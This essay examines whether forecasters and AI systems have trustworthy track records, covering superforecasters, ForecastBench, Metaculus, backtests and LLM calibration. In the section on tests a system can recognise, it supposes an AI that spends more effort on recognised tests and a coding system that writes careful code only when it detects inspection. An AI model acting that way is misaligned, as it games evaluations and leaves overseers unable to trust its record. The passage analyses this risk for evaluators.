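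Kahneman and Klein thought, though, that long-range political forecasting was itself impossible. They imagined that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but they doubted that anyone could know how.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that directly test that claim. Forecasters in both years estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Those in 1997 also estimated how likely borders were to change through secession, war or negotiation.

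The table shows the Brier scores of specialists and of other well-educated forecasters. The "base rate" rows show the score from always forecasting the true frequency of change for that period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
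| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Everyone's scores got worse over time, partly because the questions got harder. Only 2% of the nuclear questions had the answer "yes" after five years, compared with 12% after 25, so a forecaster who said "no" to everything would have scored very well at five years. The nuclear specialists improved relative to the base rate, only matching it at five years but scoring half as much at 25 (lower is better). On borders, forecasters' advantage over the base rate fell from a third at five years to about an eighth at 25.

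A measure of discrimination avoids most of this problem. It pairs a forecast about a country that changed with one about a country that didn't, and counts how often the first is higher, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to three commentators, reports that the nuclear specialists scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25, while the other forecasters fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, both groups fell from about 86% to 75%.

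The specialists' 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons discriminated better than anyone's five-year forecasts about borders, so a minister who judged forecasts only by their time horizon would have trusted the wrong ones.

One of the commentators, the political scientist Daniel Treisman, suggests that expertise helps most when events are moderately regular, because everyone can predict very regular events and nobody can predict very irregular ones. Building a nuclear bomb requires particular technology and a government that wants one badly enough to accept sanctions, whereas borders change for varied local reasons, and few people are experts on both Sudan and Quebec.

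This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a small amount of data. The 1988 survey had 13 forecasters, 4 of them nuclear specialists, and the 1997 survey had 34, 11 of them specialists. Only three countries on the lists declared themselves nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006. Pakistan's tests followed India's, so these three cases weren't fully independent. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, survey and period as separate, which makes the result look firmer than it is. Still, the specialists gave the three countries an average chance of 71% to 75% over 25 years, compared with 51% to 54% from the other forecasters. The specialists also gave lower chances to most of the countries that never built a bomb.

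The specialists' good record also depended on there being no nuclear war. In 1997 they put the chance of one within ten years at 5% on average, and the others at 13%. If a war had broken out in that time, the specialists' average score on the nuclear war questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues hoped that accuracy over 25 years might show whose forecasts for the next century to believe. But the two groups' averages for nuclear war within a hundred years were 40% and 42%, so it made little difference which group one trusted.

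### Superforecasters against experts on human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a larger test, in which superforecasters and experts disagreed a great deal. In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered 172 questions about threats such as artificial intelligence, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions were due to resolve within a few years and others in 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over several months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

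According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. Karger and colleagues (2023) found in *Forecasting existential risks* that months of argument did little to bring people's views closer together.

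By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could easily have been due to chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

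Neither group beat two simple reference forecasts, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow trends, which continued. Tetlock had similarly said in Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020) that extrapolation is hard to beat and that the skill lies in knowing when a trend will change. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't beat the forecast that the current trend would continue.

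### What they missed about AI

Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes of four questions. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025.

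| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 according to the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters'. That factor of about 65 would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But the outcomes were closely related, because AI was improving quickly at many tasks at once. If we treat them as a single event and use each group's average probability, the factor is only about 2.5 (24.6% / 9.7%).

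Experts' forecasts were closer than superforecasters' on AI but further off on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their better forecasts on AI may reflect a tendency to be optimistic about technology in their own field rather than greater foresight.

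Forecasters can also change their approach after a miss. In early 2026 the institute published results from its regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who were asked when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of AI systems' forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than the experts in 2022, but now gave the earliest date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to calling them bullish, because many of them thought an early AI win would reflect the test's design more than better judgement. Even so, it would have been wrong to assume that superforecasters would keep giving later dates than experts.

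### What equal accuracy says about extinction

The experts did as well as the superforecasters on the questions that have resolved. This weakens the argument for preferring the superforecasters' 1% to the experts' 6% on the grounds that only the superforecasters had proved their accuracy. But the results don't show that the two groups are equally reliable about extinction, or that the truth lies halfway between their estimates, because the scored questions hardly covered what they disagree about.

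Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will build an AI capable of wiping out humanity by 2100, and a 2% chance that such an AI would wipe out humanity if built. Multiplying these gives a 1% risk of extinction from AI. The misses on AI progress are a good reason to raise the 50%, but even if she raised it to 100%, her estimate of the risk would only be 2%. Someone who says 6% must disagree with her about how dangerous such an AI would be, and scores on maths problems can't show which of them is right about that.

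The institute also checked whether people who were more accurate on the 38 questions saw more or less long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. Accuracy on short-term questions might be unrelated to views about long-term risk, but luck can also strongly affect scores on only 38 questions. If the true correlation between accuracy and seeing less risk were 0.2, and luck in the scores reduced the measured correlation to 0.13, the institute would probably have missed the relationship, because with 169 people chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15.

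Waiting until 2100 will reveal little about whether the superforecasters or the experts gave the better estimate of humanity's chance of survival. Survival would favour the superforecasters only slightly, because they considered it about 1.05 times as likely as the experts did (0.99 / 0.94), and nobody could score the forecasts if humanity died out.

### Best evidence available, or nearly irrelevant?

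Tetlock and colleagues describe two camps. Meliorists think that some long-range questions are predictable, and that forecasters' records help show whom to believe about them. Radical sceptics think that small accidents soon push history off course, so any apparent skill at long range is luck. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range forecasts "read more like opinion polls". A long-range forecast depends on many more intermediate events than a short-range one, and any of them could go differently.

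Meliorists reply that giving a record no weight means being certain that nothing carries over. This is a good reply to the most extreme sceptics, but it shows only that the weight should be more than zero. A sensible sceptic could accept that and still think the weight should be tiny.

The disagreement is about how strongly accuracy on short questions correlates with accuracy on long ones. Suppose the minister has to choose between two advisers and picks the one with the better record on short questions. If the correlation were 0.65, as it was between one year's accuracy and the next in the Good Judgment Project, she would pick the better long-range forecaster about 73% of the time. If it were 0.2, she would do so about 56% of the time. Both camps would then have a point, because the record might be the best evidence she had and still be little better than tossing a coin.

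Nobody has measured this correlation well. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives one reason, which is that many old forecasts were too vague to judge now. The 1988 and 1997 surveys avoid that problem, but they don't measure the correlation reliably either. When Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, the 1997 forecasters who had expected this scored better on the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year questions all at once. Their short-range and long-range scores would therefore be correlated even if they had no general skill.

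A fair test would score the same people on short and long questions about different events, with enough unrelated subjects to even out the luck. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that each camp should choose questions it expects the other to get wrong, and commit to a bet before seeing the results. In their example, sceptics give a 10% chance to finding that expertise substantially affects forecasts more than 25 years ahead, and meliorists give it 50%. If researchers found the effect, someone undecided between the camps should become 83% confident in the meliorists (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1)). If they didn't, that person should become 64% confident in the sceptics. The camps could make the same kind of bet about short-range records.

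More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after people answered them. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether the people who did well on the first 38 also do well on these. Some could be quite informative, such as whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he says so, the experts will have given the result nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters' probability will have been only 1.09 times the experts'.

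## What the track records of AI forecasters show

The minister could also ask an AI system whether the border will close. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch sells AI forecasts that cost a few dollars and take ten minutes. An AI system can also build a track record much faster than a person because it can make several hundred forecasts in a day, although none can be scored until the questions resolve.

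Developers build most of these forecasters on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They usually add software that searches the news and combines several answers into one probability.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on yes-or-no questions. Epoch AI notes that the systems can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows the answers when the systems make their forecasts.

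Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from templates and public data series. For example, a question might be whether a share price will be higher next month than it is now. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus and cover topics from wars to football. Forecasters receive each market question with the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens means traders put the event's chance at roughly 36%.

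Entrants answer different questions at different times, so the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. A pseudonymous forum writer, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the benchmark's published code to explain how. On market questions, the difficulty of a question is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. The institute subtracts this from the forecaster's score, adds back the average difficulty of all market questions ($C$), and converts the result to a scale on which higher is better:

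$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{forecaster's Brier} - \text{market's Brier} + C}\,\right)$$

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one round of questions. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, they scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100. Their index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, when $C$ was 0.077. Their forecasts hadn't changed, but newly resolved questions had raised $C$, so index figures from different months aren't comparable.

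A new system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because early rankings are unstable. Even after 50 days, only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions stay there. A preliminary leaderboard ranks systems sooner, usually about ten days after they enter, but only on dataset questions.

### Are they as good as superforecasters?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large, in the same direction, 41% of the time.

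This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, because a test with few questions will often miss a real difference. On market questions, Cassi's system was ahead of the superforecasters' median forecast by about 0.005 in Brier score, the first time any AI system had been ahead. Dominus calculated a margin of error for each of them, and together these imply that Cassi's true lead could be as large as 0.029, or that it could be behind by 0.020. Both figures are larger than the superforecasters' advantage over the market, which was 0.017.

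The institute itself similarly warns that the results may change as more questions resolve, that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and that the evidence supports parity more than an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published the same month, puts more weight on the 2024 date. AI systems keep improving, while the superforecasters' score comes from a single occasion when they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments support its view that teams forecast better. Good Judgment had also pointed out in April that AI developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters couldn't do.

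The comparison favours the humans in one respect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that it compared a single AI model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. According to Good Judgment, the crowd consisted of about eight superforecasters per question. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines the forecasts of several models.

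Asking superforecasters again is the obvious way to settle this. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Did they add anything to the market price?

Everyone receives a market price, so an entrant can get a decent score just by repeating it. Good Judgment quotes the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. The humans used the prices too. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

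Dominus concluded that 442 of 527 entries had done significantly worse than the market price they were shown, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. The figures Dominus quotes from the institute's July post are accurate, but they compare the entries with the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the one in the instructions. Where both prices are known, the newer one scored 0.077 and the older one 0.084 (lower is better). A system that repeated the price it was given would therefore do worse than the newer price, and over enough questions it could be among the 442.

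Even against the older price, about three-quarters of the leaderboard entries (204 of 273) did no better than they would have by copying it. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right standard for systems with web access, which seems fair, since those systems can look it up.

The institute also ran its own simple models with and without the price. Without it, they had a median index of 51.5, barely better than the 50 they would get by always forecasting 50%. With it, they reached 68.1, but simply copying the price would have scored about 70.9.

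Before any correction for the number of tests, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) clearly beat the newer price. Dominus argues that they need no correction because other people had named them before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard from the beginning. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had named because it did well on many of the same questions, so Cassi's later results would be a fairer test.

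Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by giving a 100% chance to a rate cut when traders put the chance in the low 90s. One such success is weak evidence. Compared with a market forecast of 92%, a 100% forecast improved the Brier score by 0.006, and would have worsened it by 0.15 if the cut hadn't come.

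### Metaculus's professionals

Every season, the forecasting site Metaculus gives the same new questions to ten professional forecasters (Pros) and to AI systems (bots), which avoids comparing the bots with old human forecasts. The Pros have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another, while the bots have the last hour and a half and can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chooses the ten bots on its team by their results on other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions it shares with the Pros.

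On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes the probability that each team gave to the actual outcome, and the bot team's score is:

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{Pro team's probability}}\right)$$

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The table's last column converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the Pros put at 70%.

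| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

In July 2026, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's statement that its Pros led bots by a large margin. That September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the Pros' spring lead on 99 questions was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.247). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found an even smaller gap (p = 0.935).

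The results are close, but 99 questions are too few to show that the teams are equal. The spring scores varied so much from question to question that Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 1.25. Metaculus also reports that the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions. The bots made up most of the difference by winning by larger margins.

In spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every individual bot, and in summer four did. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, much worse than the team of the ten best bots.

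### A cup and a fortune

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The cup is weaker evidence than the Pro comparisons. Its human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and its scoring rewards forecasts that are close to the truth for longest, which helps a program that can check the news at any hour. In August, AI systems already held five of the top ten places. That month Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, described results like these as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

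Reported trading profits are even weaker evidence, because the traders with the highest returns get the most attention. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million (35 / 1,940,000). If a million people tried by staking everything on each bet, about 18 would succeed. Millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Few of them can be taking that approach, so skill probably contributed to the developer's profit. But nobody has published the results of everyone else who traded with AI tools, and the profit also depended on how much the developer chose to stake.

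FutureSearch, which came fifth in the cup, reported a 6% gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio. This result is less selected, but three months of trading could easily gain or lose 6% by luck. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (August 2026) mentions a benchmark on which it found only simulated trades, which lost money.

### Whose record is it?

An AI company can replace its model overnight with one it trained differently and sell it under nearly the same name. The new version has no track record of its own, whereas a human adviser who has learned something new since last year is still much the same forecaster. The old version's good record is a reason to expect good forecasts from the new version, much as Goldman's novice may trust someone trained by a proven expert, but the new version still needs testing.

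Newer versions of a model aren't always better forecasters. In spring 2026 Metaculus gave 65 of its own bots nearly identical tasks and the same written instructions. The table shows the average scores of four of them, where zero is the average for the group and higher is better.

| Model | Standard setting | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.6 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (newer) | 6.5 | 8.6 |

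The newer model did better on the standard setting and worse on the other, though luck could explain both differences. The setting had a more consistent effect, as all eight models that Metaculus compared with and without extra reasoning did better with it. A buyer therefore needs to know the setting as well as the name "GPT-5.1" to tell which of the model's two records to expect.

Metaculus and ForecastBench tested the software around the models as well as the models themselves. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is irrelevant, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple bot with one set of instructions came second out of 96 in Metaculus's bot tournament. By spring 2026, the best such bot came 18th out of 173. A Metaculus chart still showed AI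 far behind the professionals in May 2026, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that it covered only general models such as GPT and Claude, without the software that forecasting companies add.

A track record therefore belongs to a particular model with particular settings, instructions and search tools. Metaculus lets developers change their bots during a tournament, so even a single season's record may mix several versions. The minister should ask which version made the forecasts and whether she would be using the same one.

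She should also ask how many versions the company entered, in case it is advertising the luckiest. With 527 entries on ForecastBench, some would lead by luck even if all were equally good.

### Tests on the past

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so developers often use a *backtest*, in which the system forecasts events whose outcomes people already know. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) makes the same point and adds that live scores from different periods are hard to compare, whereas other researchers can repeat a backtest.

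An AI forecaster tested on past events may already have the answer, either because it learned the outcome in training or because its searches turn up something written afterwards. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* limits searches to material published before the forecast date. That can't remove what a model learned in training, so the questions also have to be about events later than its training data. Even a page with an early date can reveal the outcome if its publisher has since updated it or added links to later news.

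A small leak can matter a lot. Suppose a system would have a Brier score of 0.149 without leaks, but the answers to one question in ten leak and it gets those questions exactly right. Its score falls to 0.134. The best two models in FutureSearch's comparison had these scores, so a leak of this size could have made the runner-up look as good as the winner.

Backtests can also mislead without any leak. The Hindustan Times describes how companies wipe a bot's memory, change its instructions, and rerun it on the same past questions as often as they like. This is a useful way to find mistakes, and it can't be done with a person. But a developer who tries a thousand sets of instructions and keeps the best is selecting partly for luck, and has to test that set again on new questions.

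### Tests that a system can recognise

A system might also work differently in a test than it does for the minister. ForecastBench's dataset questions follow fixed templates, so a developer could write software that recognises them and spends more computing power on them. A system might also learn to recognise them without anyone intending it.

A system that recognised a test would still have to forecast, since it couldn't learn next month's share price that way. But if it tried harder on tests, its record would overstate how well it does on questions that get less effort. The minister can reduce this problem by recording and scoring the forecasts she asks for in her ordinary work. The risk is greater for other kinds of work, such as coding, where a system that writes safe code whenever it detects an inspection, and careless code otherwise, could pass every inspection.

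### Harder kinds of question

Nearly all these results come from questions about whether something will happen within a few months, but the minister may care more about what will happen *if* she does something. Astral Codex Ten, in a November 2026 post based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes what little researchers know about such conditional questions.

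A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance that the border closes if the minister sends an envoy. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The people there expected gradual improvement, but thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They were preparing a new test, with results due in a few months. Track records on conditional questions grow slowly because a forecast can be scored only if its condition is met.

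Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell the minister whether to send an envoy. Suppose that ministers have faced 100 disputes and mostly sent envoys to the tense ones:

| | Envoy sent | No envoy |
|---|---|---|
| Tense disputes | 12 of 30 borders closed (40%) | 6 of 10 closed (60%) |
| Calm disputes | 0 of 10 closed (0%) | 5 of 50 closed (10%) |
| All disputes | 12 of 40 closed (30%) | 11 of 60 closed (18%) |

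In both tense and calm disputes, borders closed less often when an envoy went. But a forecaster who knows only the totals should give a 30% chance of closure if an envoy goes and 18% if none does. Both numbers are right, though they make envoys look harmful. The minister needs a *causal forecast*, which estimates the difference the envoy makes.

One approach is to ask for a separate conditional forecast for each combination of circumstances that might matter, such as whether a dispute is tense or calm. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but not for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The approach fails if the forecaster leaves out a circumstance that matters.

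Causal forecasts are difficult to check because the minister can't both send an envoy and not send one. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see what difference the change made. Success in a game may not carry over to foreign policy, but the tests can at least show whether a system confuses causal questions with conditional ones.

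Researchers know even less about long-range questions. ForecastBench includes some that reach ten years ahead, but few of those have resolved. The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored all came from people. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting company, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but he based this on experience, not a rigorous test. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal experiment would ask an AI with no knowledge of modern events to predict them. This backtest would cover decades, but a single modern document in the AI's training data could spoil it.

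Astral Codex Ten reports that the best AI forecasters, like the best human ones, have underestimated progress in AI year after year. Some experts think this is one large error that affected many related questions. Others suspect that starting from base rates, which works well elsewhere, works badly in a field that changes so fast.

### Checking summaries and code

People use AI systems more often for ordinary work, such as summarising documents or writing code, than for forecasts. They can check this work straight away, by comparing a summary with the original or testing a program, instead of waiting for an outcome. They can then build a track record by checking a random sample.

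Suppose the minister's office has 10,000 AI summaries, and an official draws 60 at random, checks them carefully and finds no errors. The error rate could still be above zero. If a proportion $p$ of the summaries contain an error, the chance of drawing 60 good ones is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

If more than about 5% of the summaries were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 60 would be less than 5%. An error-free sample of 60 therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the error rate. For an error-free sample of $n$, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so a bound of 1% takes about 300 checks and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the official finds one error among the 60, the bound rises to about 8%.

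A bound of 5% may be less comforting than it sounds, since it allows for nearly 500 faulty summaries out of 10,000. It also applies only under certain conditions:

- The official has to draw the sample at random from all the summaries. Checking the 60 shortest shows little about the long ones.
- The checks have to catch every error. If the official notices only half of them, the bound doubles to about 10%.
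- The official has to count every sample. With a true error rate of 5%, a sample of 60 will be clean about 5% of the time, so someone who keeps drawing new samples until one is clean has a 61% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts.
- The work has to stay the same. The bound covers the 10,000 summaries, and next month's only if the model, its instructions and the kind of document haven't changed.

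The bound also treats all errors alike. A misspelt name and a missing "not" each count as one, so an office that worries about serious errors should define and count those separately.

Random checks are especially poor at catching a rare but disastrous fault. If one program in 10,000 contains a security hole that would let an intruder into the ministry's network, checking 60 at random has a 0.6% chance of finding it. The office would do better to check every program that handles passwords or outside connections and sample the rest at random.

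## Whether AI systems know how sure to be

An official who checks AI summaries at random will spend most of her time on good ones. If the system gave a reliable probability that each summary was right, she could check the doubtful ones first and catch more errors in the same time. If an AI system gives the minister 1987 as the expiry date of a border treaty, she also needs to know whether that date has a 95% or a 40% chance of being right.

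### Three ways to measure confidence

A language model writes its answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers can look up the probability the model gave to the words in its answer. They can also ask it to state how confident it is, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

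A language model assigns probabilities to words, which is different from giving the probability that an answer is true. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives 50% to "Canberra", 30% to "It's Canberra" and 20% to "Sydney". The two correct wordings total 80%, but neither gets more than 50% on its own. Long answers also get low probabilities, because the probabilities of their words multiply. Twenty words at 90% each come to only 12%. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, since the answer is a single letter.

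Counting agreement also solves the problem of wording, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer. If the question is asked ten times, about eight answers will name Canberra. Disagreement can be a useful warning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. But agreement fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model always answered 2 or 3, so at least half of its answers agreed on a wrong number.

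A model generates a *stated confidence*, such as "80%", the same way it generates any other text, so the number need not match the probabilities behind the answer. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cites research showing that the two often differ. A stated confidence is still the easiest measure for an ordinary user to get, and it can apply to a whole page of text or a future event.

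The measures differ most when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Once it has written a page of argument for 1987, ending with "so the treaty must have expired in", it may give "1987" a probability close to 100%, however doubtful the argument was. Asking the question again from the beginning can reveal the doubt, because the model may reason differently the next time.

### Why later training made calibration worse

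In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported that large language models were fairly well calibrated if researchers put the questions in a suitable format, and that larger models were better calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the probabilities the model gave its answers to multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were correct. The two were close after *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, but noticeably further apart after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the kinds of answers they want.

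Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining helps calibration. Pretraining uses the logarithmic scoring rule, a proper scoring rule that penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If a model gives a probability of 60% to each of a group of continuations that come next 70% of the time, it can lower its penalty by raising those probabilities, so training tends to remove this sort of error.

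A reward for right answers has a different effect. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer B has a 60% chance of being right and answer C has 40%. If it writes B with probability $q$ and gets a point when it is right, it can expect:

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This is highest when $q = 1$, so training pushes the model towards always writing B. The probability that it writes B rises to 100%, while the chance that B is right stays at 60%. This may explain part of what happened to GPT-4, though OpenAI's rewards were more complicated than a point for each right answer.

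Good calibration in pretraining doesn't make a model truthful, however. A model that has no idea when somebody was born can be perfectly calibrated by giving each day of the year a probability of 1/365, but any date it writes will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to make up at least 20% of birthdays. (The share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be new to the model, an idea that comes from Alan Turing.) Later training has to teach the model to write "I don't know" instead.

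### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 30% confident scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should guess, and the same is true at 1%. If a wrong answer is penalised one point, guessing at 30% confidence scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the model should abstain.

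With a penalty of $L$ for a wrong answer, a guess at confidence $c$ earns $c - (1-c)L$ on average. This is above zero only when $c$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guess only if more confident than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep making things up partly because developers choose between them using tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a ten-point scale on which an answer with factual errors could score higher than "I don't know".

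A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 questions if errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

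On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini, but that is because it guessed more often. When the researchers told both models to guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

Their remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess only when the risk is worth taking. In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

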